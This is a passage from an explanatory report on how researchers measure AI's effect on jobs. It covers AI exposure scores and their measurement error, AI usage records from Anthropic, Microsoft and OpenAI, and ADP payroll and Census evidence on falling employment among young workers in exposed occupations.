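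Mouchel and colleagues compared β with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for and found a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations. This figure overstates how well β predicts use, because Anthropic's measure counts the use of a task only if the 2023 ratings had already marked the task as exposed. When an exposed task that people bring to Claude is compared with one they don't, β ranks the first higher only about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. So β mainly separates work that AI might do from work it can't, such as manual labour, and is little help in identifying which of the possible tasks people give to AI. The 2026 ratings do better, at 64 to 67 percent, partly because they distinguish more than three levels.

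There is much less evidence that the scores predict employment. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* concludes that nobody can yet know whether the scores are right, because there is no evidence to check them against. A high score does not mean that employment will fall. British occupations that ranked high in 2017 tended to increase their share of employment by 2023–24, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study of South Korea in which Felten's early scores were associated with higher employment. Neither result rules out displacement by generative AI, which arrived only at the end of the British period.

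*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* provides the closest thing to a test of the scores on new data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported their results in August 2025, the kept-pace gap for young workers was 15 percent. Over the next eleven months of data, it widened to 19 percent, using scores that dated from 2023. This is some evidence that the scores pick out the jobs AI affects, but a slump in office hiring with another cause could also have continued, and the same scores show no comparable gap for experienced workers.

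### What errors in a score do to the estimates

Suppose that an occupation's measured score equals its true exposure plus a random error. The estimated effect of exposure on employment is then too small, by a known proportion:

estimated effect = true effect × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of true exposure across occupations and *E* is the variance of the error. Economists call the shrinkage "attenuation" and the fraction the "reliability" of the score. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single AI model's task ratings at 0.75 and that of nine models' average ratings at 0.96. If these values also held for whole occupations, and an extra 0.1 points of exposure truly lowered employment by 4 percent, a study would find a fall of 3 percent using one model's score and 3.8 percent using the nine-model average.

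Misclassifying workers also shrinks the difference a study finds between groups. If a fifth of the workers in each group belong in the other one, a true difference of 20 percentage points in employment growth appears as 12.

Attenuation gets worse when a study controls for something closely related to exposure. Across British occupations, exposure and the share of people working from home have a correlation of 0.82. A study that controls for remote work in effect compares occupations with similar amounts of it, and those occupations differ little in true exposure. The random error, however, is as large as before. With a correlation of 0.82, the reliability of one model's score falls from 0.75 to

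(0.75 − 0.82²) / (1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.24

and the estimate falls from 3 percent to about 1 percent, although the true effect is still 4 percent. An analyst could easily conclude that remote work explains the whole pattern. With the nine-model average, the estimate would be about 3.5 percent.

Henseke and colleagues found that such estimates can depend heavily on method when they studied British job advertisements. Before they controlled for remote work, the scores from all nine models linked higher exposure to fewer advertisements after 2022. Once they controlled for it, seven models' scores linked higher exposure to significantly more advertisements and two showed almost no relation, so a researcher using only one model could have found either.

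Purely random error in exposure scores pulls an estimate towards zero, but other errors can push it in either direction. Suppose AI has had no effect on jobs, but raters overrate the exposure of software occupations because people talk so much about AI and programming. If software firms are cutting staff after hiring too many people in the pandemic, the overrated occupations shrink and the study finds an AI effect that does not exist. If AI does have an effect but the overrated occupations are growing for other reasons, the same mistake can hide it. Averaging scores from more models does not help if they all make this mistake, which they might because they were trained on many of the same texts.

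Yin and colleagues conclude that the error in AI-generated scores is not purely random. When they ran the same analysis of employment with each model's scores, the largest estimated effect on individuals was 2.4 times the smallest. An estimate for counties changed from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one, depending on the model. Some of this variation may come from differences in scale. If one model gives every occupation half the score that another does, the estimated effect per point doubles, even though both models rank the occupations identically. Sorting occupations into fifths by score removes this problem, but models can still disagree about which occupations are most exposed.

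### When several scores give the same answer

Researchers who use exposure scores can reasonably argue that their results often do not depend on which score they choose. The gap for young workers in ADP's records persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues replace β with either version of Felten's score, a score for suitability for machine learning, or one based on the use of Microsoft's Copilot. The machine learning check is the most reassuring, since that score ranks occupations rather differently. Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, use several measures in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* because of Yin and colleagues' findings.

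A Brookings review reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag also tried several exposure scores, using the household survey, and reached broadly the same conclusion with each. But they found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. The choice of score therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason studies disagree. These two studies differ in their data, in the outcome they measure and in whether they single out young workers.

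Agreement between scores would be stronger evidence if their errors were independent, but many of the scores draw on the same O\*NET descriptions, and the ones for generative AI all rank educated office work highly. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* argues that Felten's and Eloundou's scores largely reflect how much mental work an occupation involves. Henseke and colleagues' index predicts whether a worker uses information-sharing software about as well as it predicts whether the worker uses AI. If employers cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, scores like these would all show a decline in exposed occupations. The gap in ADP's records shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, though that could also happen if AI mainly affects educated workers. Webb's patent-based score has little to do with mental work, so it would be a more independent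 check, but nobody has shown that it measures AI exposure correctly.

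## What do the usage records of AI services reveal?

Exposure scores are based on judgements about what AI could do. Companies that run AI services can see from their usage records what people actually ask AI to do, often within seconds. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI now publish summaries of these records, sorted by task or occupation. The records are the earliest sign that AI is doing a task, but they rarely show what happened to anyone who did it before.

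### From a conversation to an occupation

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, describe the method behind the Anthropic Economic Index. They took a million conversations from one week in December 2024 on the free and individual paid versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude itself then did most of the sorting:

1. Claude drops conversations that could not involve an occupational task.
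2. It assigns each remaining conversation to one O\*NET task. The full list is too long for a single prompt, so Claude picks one of 12 broad groups, then a narrower group, then a task.
3. It labels how the user and the AI worked together. Handing over a whole task, or pasting in error messages until the code runs, counts as automation use. Refining a draft together, asking for an explanation or having one's own work checked counts as complementary use.
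4. To protect privacy, the system removes any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.
5. The researchers add up conversations by occupation. If a task belongs to three occupations, each gets a third of its conversations.

Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37 percent of use. AI complemented the user's effort in 57 percent of conversations and automated the task in 43 percent. About 36 percent of occupations had recorded use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4 percent in at least three quarters. The threshold for recorded use is low, since a task counts if it appears in 15 conversations per million. Physical therapy reached a quarter of its tasks through conversations about research and patient education, but some of these may have come from patients.

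Classification errors are a fairly small problem here. When the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, Claude had assigned an acceptable task to 86 percent. In a similar check of step 3, it had assigned the best label to 90.7 percent. Even if every wrong label had confused automation with complementary use, at the same error rate in both directions, the true automation share would be about 41 percent instead of 43.

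Correct labels can also mislead, and this matters more than wrong ones. About 23 percent of the conversations that passed the first step were unrelated to the user's work, so a person planning their own diet is counted as AI use in dietitians' work. Someone who gets a draft from Claude in one exchange, then spends an hour rewriting it, is counted as a case of automation.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) replaced the index's one-week samples with continuous sampling that can show use by the hour. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. However, publication is slower than collection. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public index page still listed 26 June as its last update.

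The published figures are also mostly shares of use, which can hide changes in volume. If customer service falls from 10 to 5 percent of conversations while total use triples, AI is handling 50 percent more customer service. OpenAI (2026) reported that the balance between work and personal use of ChatGPT on consumer accounts followed past trends in the first quarter, but both could have grown rapidly.

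New products can change the figures too. In Anthropic's June report, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 exchanges in the chat products but a single prompt in Claude Code, a tool that works through long tasks by itself. If writers switch from chat to Claude Code, measured automation rises, even if the same people publish the same number of posts.

### What the user wants and what the AI does

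*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, separates the user's goal from the AI's action, which Anthropic's method combines. It covers about 100,000 randomly chosen US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Each conversation was classified once by the work activities in the user's goal and once by those in the AI's action. If someone asks how to mend a leaking tap, for example, the goal is a repair, which is a plumber's task, and the action is giving advice, which is an adviser's. In 40 percent of conversations, the goal and the action had no activities in common.

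Each occupation's score adds up its work activities:

score = Σ (importance × completion rate × scope)

The sum includes only activities that make up at least 0.05 percent of use. Importance is the activity's weight in the occupation, the completion rate is how often Copilot finishes the task, and scope is how often it handles at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity with an importance of 0.3, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12 to the sum. The researchers calculate one score for goals and another for actions, then average them.

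Because of the cutoff, an activity with 5 percent of use counts no more than one with 0.05 percent, so programmers and other heavy users can't dominate the score. But once an activity has passed the cutoff, further growth in its use doesn't raise the score, so the score is poor at tracking displacement from month to month.

Tomlinson and colleagues also found that people often disagree about which activities a conversation involves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.51 between two people and 0.40 between the AI classifier and people. Across occupations, the final score has a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, so the jobs that score highly on recorded use are broadly similar to those that experts rated highly.

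### When workers take on other people's tasks

Anthropic and Microsoft infer occupations from tasks. OpenAI has data on some users' actual occupations, because people who sign up for its business product state their role. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) linked these roles to more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users in eight fields, such as sales, design and engineering. They classed 61.5 percent of the messages as generic work, such as writing emails. Another 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned a different one. Excluding the generic messages, 43.5 percent concerned a different occupation.

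An occupation's usage total therefore includes many people who do not work in that occupation. A designer who asks for advertising copy counts towards marketing. This matters for displacement because the person who loses work may not be the one using AI. Chin and Richmond describe a salesperson who can now explore customer data, a task that once went to an analyst. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports from Anthropic's interviews with its customers that one company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its database themselves. Those queries remove the need for an analyst, but a classifier might well label them as complementary use because AI is helping the executive.

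OpenAI also divides messages into "asking" and "doing", where "doing" means producing an output or performing a task. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. But "doing" includes editing and analysis that the user may still largely control, so its growth does not measure automation.

### Observed exposure and what it found

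In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined usage records with the older exposure ratings. Their measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible for a language model and the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for that task. Automation use gets full weight and complementary use gets half.

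The order clerk from the earlier example might spend 50 percent of the day on customers' emails, 30 percent on changing orders and 20 percent on inspecting returned goods. If Claude's users automate the emails, get help with the orders and never ask about the returns, then

observed exposure = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

The half weight is a convention, like the 0.5 in Eloundou's score. It implies that complementary use threatens jobs half as much as automation use, but evidence from the executives and their database gives reason to doubt that assumption.

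Computer programmers had the highest score, 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had a score of zero. Recorded use was far below the level rated as possible. In computer and mathematical occupations as a group, observed exposure was 33 percent and theoretical exposure 94 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less job growth from 2024 to 2034 for every additional 10 points of observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory treat this as some validation of the scores, but it shows only that two forecasts of risk agree.

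They then used the household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers who scored zero. The gap had widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *How Much Labour Displacement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) made a similar comparison with later data and found that the gap had widened by 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58.

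Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method would detect a difference in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. The most exposed quarter of workers contains roughly 40 million people, so nearly 400,000 of them could have become unemployed because of AI without the method clearly detecting it. It would detect a white-collar recession that doubled the group's unemployment rate from 3 to 6 percent.

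Unemployment figures also miss people who were never hired. The household survey interviews the same people in successive months, which let Massenkoff and McCrory count how many 22- to 25-year-olds had started a new job since the month before. In occupations with no exposure, the rate stayed at about 2 percent a month. In the most exposed occupations, it has averaged 14 percent below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. They found no such fall among older workers.

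The result is only just statistically significant, and survey respondents often misreport job changes. The young people may also have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to university. According to TechInformed, the labels for the two groups were swapped in the first version of the chart, and Anthropic corrected the error on 8 March. Still, if employers were avoiding hires instead of dismissing staff, one would expect slower hiring without higher unemployment.

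### One provider's customers

Observed exposure depends on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared Anthropic's records with the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations and 52 percent of business use, but 3.4 percent of jobs. Food preparation accounts for 8.8 percent of jobs but 0.7 percent of conversations. A larger sample from the same service would not correct this imbalance, because it would contain the same kinds of users.

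Yin and Ogut rebuilt an AI exposure score ten times, changing only the source of the usage records and keeping the task ratings, employment data and statistical method the same. The largest estimated effect on employment was 1.9 times the smallest. A standard increase in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the first release of consumer data and 0.22 points with the latest. When they used Claude's business records instead of its consumer records, the estimated effect changed from negative to positive.

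They also adjusted the records so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of the workforce. With Anthropic's data, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. It shrank by 42 percent with data from Microsoft, whose users resemble the workforce more closely.

The adjustment probably overcorrects. Programmers hold many more conversations per worker than cooks, partly because more of them have chosen Claude and partly because AI is more useful in their work. Dividing by the number of conversations per worker removes both differences, including the difference in usefulness that researchers want to measure. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and adjusted estimates as the ends of a range. For Anthropic's data, that range runs from the full effect to almost none, so a study that uses a single provider's records should show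 how its results change with another's.

### Business use outside the chat window

When a company hands its customer queries to AI, its software sends them to the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs. One would expect displacement to start here, but outsiders see less of this traffic than of any other part of the record. Handa and colleagues left out all business customers, and OpenAI's country data cover only individual accounts. Anthropic's June report includes API traffic, but only what reaches Anthropic directly, so it omits firms that use Claude through a cloud provider.

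According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), 77 percent of companies' API use followed automation patterns, compared with 43 percent in the first sample of chats. Part of the difference arises because programs that use the API rarely discuss the answers they receive, so a classifier will tend to label this use as automation even if an employee checks every result. Traffic is also the same whether a shop starts using AI to answer queries at 3 a.m., when it never had staff on duty, or uses it to replace a night shift.

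Payment records also show how businesses use AI. Ramp, a US company that provides payment cards and bill-paying software to firms, can see which of its customers pay AI providers, how much and since when. Unlike published chat data, these records identify the firm, so its AI spending can be compared with its other costs, such as payments to freelancers. The records do not show which tasks the AI does, and they miss free use and AI features bundled with other software. Like ADP's customers, Ramp's are not a random sample of employers.

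### Hours spent and hours saved

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in a given provider's usage records, including those who don't use AI at all. Meng and Chen draw on surveys in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 reported spending between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. The respondents reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or about 35 to 55 minutes in a 40-hour week.

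Saving time does not automatically reduce the number of jobs, because workers may use the time to improve their work, take on more or finish early. In a team of 50, however, 2.2 percent of hours is about one full-time job, which the employer could cut by not replacing the next person who leaves. If every employer did this, a workforce of 150 million would lose more than 3 million jobs.

Meng and Chen asked whether employment data rule out the extreme case in which employers turn all the time saved by AI into job cuts. In the surveys, each hour spent with AI saves about 0.36 hours, so in that case employment would fall by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of work time done with AI. They compared more and less exposed occupations in the household survey and found that the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.39 percent, so the extreme case remains possible. Their calculation assumes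 that AI hours rise in proportion to observed exposure, which nobody has confirmed for individual occupations. The result is not evidence that employers have made these cuts, only that studies finding no effect are too imprecise to rule them out.

The survey figures can also mislead, because people are poor judges of how much time they save and because the hours they spend using AI don't include work that a system does unsupervised. In the invented customer service company, AI answers 40 percent of the queries, but the agents could truthfully report that they spend no time with it.

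### Companies that report on their own products

The main publishers of usage records sell the services they describe, which gives them conflicting incentives. Investors and corporate buyers may welcome evidence that AI replaces expensive labour, while regulators and the public may prefer to hear that it helps workers.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Over the same period, the company hired a smaller share of junior technical staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. According to the same account, entry-level staff fell from about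 21 to 14 percent of technical headcount after March 2025, and Anthropic attributed the change to AI.

A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer junior jobs. If a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 technical staff while the junior share drops from 21 to 14 percent, the number of juniors doubles from 210 to 420. Data from one fast-growing firm also cannot show what it would have done without AI.

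Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Neely reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. This need not contradict the Census Bureau's survey, in which nearly all firms reported no effect on employment, because Anthropic interviewed only its own business customers.

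Publishing the data provides some protection against a biased account. Yin and Ogut could challenge Anthropic's measure because the company releases its usage totals by task. Outsiders still can't read the conversations, so they have to trust the company's own checks of its classifier.

### What a link to employment records would add

Suppose a rival of the invented customer service company also hands 40 percent of its queries to AI, but moves its agents to complaints and sales instead of letting the team shrink. The two firms' usage records would look identical. If researchers could link those records to each firm's monthly payroll data, including workers' occupations and ages, they would see 40 jobs disappear at one firm and none at the other. They could also check whether hiring slowed before or after the AI system started work, and whether the jobs disappeared among the people using AI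 or in another department.

Anthropic has shown that such a link is technically possible without exposing individual conversations. For its June report, it connected the usage of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year, and those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But these are expectations, and Anthropic did not track what happened to the respondents' jobs. The respondents were also far from typical, since about 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical occupations and only 12 percent were women.

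Even with linked records, researchers would need a comparison group, because firms that adopt AI early differ from those that wait. A growing firm may buy AI because it cannot hire fast enough, and a struggling one because it needs to cut costs. Employment of young people in exposed jobs has fallen in Denmark too, but according to Meng and Chen's account of the Danish research, the fall is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. Without linked records to compare workplaces, researchers could easily have attributed the fall to AI adoption.

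## What do payroll and hiring records show about exposed jobs?

Payroll records show how many people still hold a given kind of job, which usage records don't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is the most detailed study of occupations exposed to AI. It uses records from the payroll company ADP and finds that employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen well behind in these occupations, while overall employment has kept growing. Official hiring records from the United States and France show a similar pattern, but a national survey suggests that the gap is much smaller across the economy than among ADP's clients.

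### A fixed set of firms

The August 2026 revision of the study follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only full-time workers under 70, so their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, out of the 26 million on ADP's payrolls. Records from a second, smaller set of firms go back to January 2018 and show what happened before ChatGPT.

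A fixed set of firms leaves out new ADP customers, but it also selects firms that survived, which tend to grow. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at the fixed set rose by 6.3 percent, compared with 2.8 percent in official private-sector figures. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7 percent. Very few of the fixed firms have fewer than ten employees, so the sample largely misses start-ups.

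About 30 percent of records have no job title, so the researchers fill in the worker's previous title or, if there is none, the next one. They say this step largely doesn't affect the results. The pattern does hold without it, but its size changes. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 8 percent below its November 2022 level with no titles filled in, 7 percent with only previous titles used and 12 percent with both. Later titles can add workers to past months but not to the most recent one, so using them lowers measured growth. This should happen in every group, which makes the gap between groups more reliable than the measured fall in any one group.

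### Growth overall and a gap among the young

The records show no economy-wide displacement. Employment of workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6 percent for the whole sample.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. They hold 19 percent fewer jobs in the two most exposed fifths than they would if those jobs had kept pace with other young workers' jobs. The number of jobs in those two fifths fell by about 11 percent, and the rest of the gap reflects growth of about 10 percent in other young workers' jobs.

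The two most exposed fifths employed about 57 percent of the age group in November 2022, so the effect on young workers as a whole is roughly

0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes a dashboard based on similar ADP records, workers of this age held 7.4 percent of the jobs in its sample. The loss in exposed occupations is therefore 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11, or about half a percent of all jobs, too little to stand out in the total.

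The gap shrinks quickly with age. In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. The difference was 5 points at ages 26 to 30 and no more than about 3 points, in either direction, in any older group. Only the difference for the youngest workers is statistically significant.

Even among the most exposed fifth of occupations, about 30 percent employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60 percent of the least exposed fifth. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the occupations with the clearest declines.

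The fall also varies by region. In the most exposed fifth, employment of young workers fell by about 21 percent in the West and 13 percent in the Northeast, but only 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. It fell most in states where Claude use is high relative to the size of the workforce. This pattern is consistent with AI reducing employment, but those states probably also have more technology firms, which cut hiring for other reasons. ADP anonymises its clients, so the researchers cannot check whether the firms that shed young workers are the ones that adopted AI.

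### Fewer hires, and fewer departures too

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. For each group of workers, defined by age and exposure, they add up hires and separations over twelve months and divide each total by the group's headcount a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen in every group. Among young workers, the drop in the separation rate was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. The drop in the hiring rate was larger in the most exposed occupations, which accounts for the gap in employment.

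Payroll records do not show why someone left, so there could have been AI layoffs even though total separations fell, if quits fell by more than dismissals rose. But the figures rule out a rise in departures large enough to explain the missing young workers.

The size of an age group only four years wide depends heavily on new hires. Suppose a firm employs 400 people aged 22 to 25, a hundred of each age, and nobody leaves. Each year a hundred turn 26 and the firm hires a hundred graduates aged 22. If it starts hiring only 80 a year, the group shrinks to 380 after one year and to 320 after four, a drop of 20 percent. The number of 26- to 30-year-olds does not change in that time.

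A hiring slowdown, whatever its cause, would therefore show up first among the youngest workers, which weakens the argument that stable employment among experienced workers points to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and other occupations differ less in how much they rely on new entrants. The example also suggests a test. If firms have hired fewer graduates since 2023 and do not make up for it by hiring people in their late twenties, the gap should spread to the 26 to 30 group from about 2027. The Stanford dashboard already shows faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

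### Automation use, experience and pay

Exposure scores do not distinguish jobs that AI takes over from jobs it makes easier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use Anthropic's figures for automation and complementary use, and compare occupations on these two measures and total use together.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation use. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and smaller for older workers. Complementary use had no clear relation to young workers' employment, and at ages 41 to 49 it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. When the researchers repeated the analysis with later usage data, which include business traffic through the API, the estimate for automation and young workers fell only slightly, to 8 points.

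They call this age pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might affect jobs. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously hit the automated occupations hardest. But the result depends on Anthropic's labels, which describe the person using AI but not any colleague who loses work as a result.

The researchers also compared jobs by the kind of knowledge they require. They used an OpenAI model to score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, and on tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those high in tacit knowledge. However, the result for young workers is not statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect a poor market for graduates.

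Employers who need fewer juniors could also pay them less, but so far there is little sign of this. Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, have followed similar paths in exposed and other occupations. An average could hide a pay cut, because a firm that stops hiring juniors is left with longer-serving and better-paid staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at two groups separately:

- **People who stayed with the same firm:** pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but at all ages.
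- **Young people starting a new job:** pay had no obvious relation to exposure.

Both sets of differences are small compared with the gap in employment. The salary data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay in ways the records don't show.

### Three headlines in a year

As a monitoring record, the study has been less steady than its headlines suggest.

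| Version | Data up to | Headline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Decline after adjusting for events at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Same |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace gap, with no adjustment |

The headline gap rose by six points, but its last figure uses a new measure. On the kept-pace measure, the gap widened by only four points, from 15 to 19 percent. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report both figures in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and present the change as a steady widening. They prefer the new measure because it requires no modelling choices.

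The old measure compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a software company stops all hiring, the national count of young programmers falls and the kept-pace gap widens. But hiring stops in every occupation at that firm, so the old measure's adjusted estimate should not change. This estimate comes closer to isolating the effect of AI, although an employer could still cut exposed jobs for some other reason.

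This stricter estimate has weakened for the most exposed fifth of occupations. In the August 2025 version, it showed a relative decline of about 11 percent for young workers in those occupations, a little less than the published headline figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then improved their matching of occupation codes, filled in missing titles and added eleven months of data. With the same rules for selecting firms, the estimated decline is now about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant. For the second most exposed fifth, it grew from about 10 percent to 12 percent and is still significant. With looser rules, the declines are about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the second, both significant.

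The simple gap widened, but the adjusted estimate for the occupations that should be most affected fell by half. This is partly because it requires enough young workers in several exposure groups at the same firm, which makes it sensitive to a few reclassified job titles. The researchers acknowledge that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well it holds outside ADP's sample.

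### A public series every month

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP launched the Canaries Dashboard, which updates the main results monthly. The first release covered 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations, with data up to April. That delay of about two months is far shorter than the three-quarter delay for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators.

The dashboard tracks a fixed set of firms over five years and moves that window forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly with each release, and past values can change too. From late 2027, a five-year window will no longer include November 2022, so the lab will need a longer window or a new starting point to keep measuring change since ChatGPT's release. The lab already plans a larger sample with new weights, which may cause another break in the series.

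Each of the lab's five exposure groups contains a fifth of the occupations, but not necessarily a fifth of the workers. In November 2022 the most exposed group held 38 percent of the sample's jobs and the least exposed held 6 percent. Comparisons between the two therefore rely on a fairly small group at the bottom, especially when the lab also splits workers by age and sex.

The October 2026 update gives such a split for workers aged 22 to 25.

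| Annual change in employment | Women, since November 2022 | Women, past year | Men, since November 2022 | Men, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Young women's employment in exposed jobs has shrunk faster over the past year than before, but it has also started to fall in the least exposed jobs. The difference in growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 1.8 points for women in the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points since ChatGPT's release. For men it narrowed from 5.2 to 4.2 points. On this measure, employment in the two groups is still diverging, but more slowly, and exposure accounts for less of young women's recent losses.

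The lab says the dashboard records correlations. It also cites a February 2026 analysis in which, with the broadest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab attributes earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI.

### The gap in a national survey

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, records occupation and age and covers workers at all kinds of employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to check their results for 2022 to 2024. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth at ADP's clients was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. In the survey, growth was 2.2 points lower, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Sampling error in the survey is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

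The next table breaks the difference down by industry, with the survey limited to full-time employees so that it resembles ADP's sample.

| Growth in the most exposed fifth minus the least exposed, 2022–2024 (percentage points) | ADP | Survey | Survey's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
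| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |
| All industries | −13.2 | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where one would expect AI to matter most. These industries employ 34 percent of the ADP group but only 21.5 percent of the survey group. But this difference in industry mix explains little of the overall disagreement. Weighting ADP's five gaps by the survey's industry shares instead of ADP's own changes the average only from about −13 to −11.

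The ADP data and the survey differ mostly on young workers in the least exposed jobs, who serve as the comparison group. ADP shows faster growth in these jobs in every industry group, by between 4 and 27 points. In education, health and public administration, for example, young people's employment in the least exposed jobs rose by 15 percent at ADP's clients but fell by 12 percent in the survey. For the most exposed jobs, the two sources are never more than 10 points apart, and in two of the five industry groups ADP shows growth a few points slower than the survey does. ADP's fixed set of growing firms may therefore give a reasonable picture of exposed jobs but exaggerate how well other young workers are doing, which would inflate the kept-pace gap.

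The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey, which altered the survey's weights, and it advises users to compare percentages across years instead of totals. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the overall difference grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still only about a third of ADP's figure.

Young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the sample. If a large ADP client stops hiring junior programmers and start-ups hire them instead, ADP's records show a loss that the national survey does not. The survey data end in 2024. ADP's gap between the top and bottom fifths has since grown to about 20 points, and nobody yet knows how much of that growth is national. The monthly household survey is more current but very noisy for such small groups. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in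 Occupations with High AI Exposure*, still find some correlation in it between exposure and falling employment, but only among younger workers. They conclude that any effect on overall unemployment is slight.

### Hiring in the Census Bureau's wage records

Official wage records offer a check that does not depend on which firms use ADP. Employers send these records to state agencies every quarter, and the Census Bureau uses them to link workers to their employers, according to Equitable Growth. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) studies workers aged 22 to 24 using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which are tabulated from these linked records. The indicators do not include occupation, so Tucker compares industries within each state by AI exposure.

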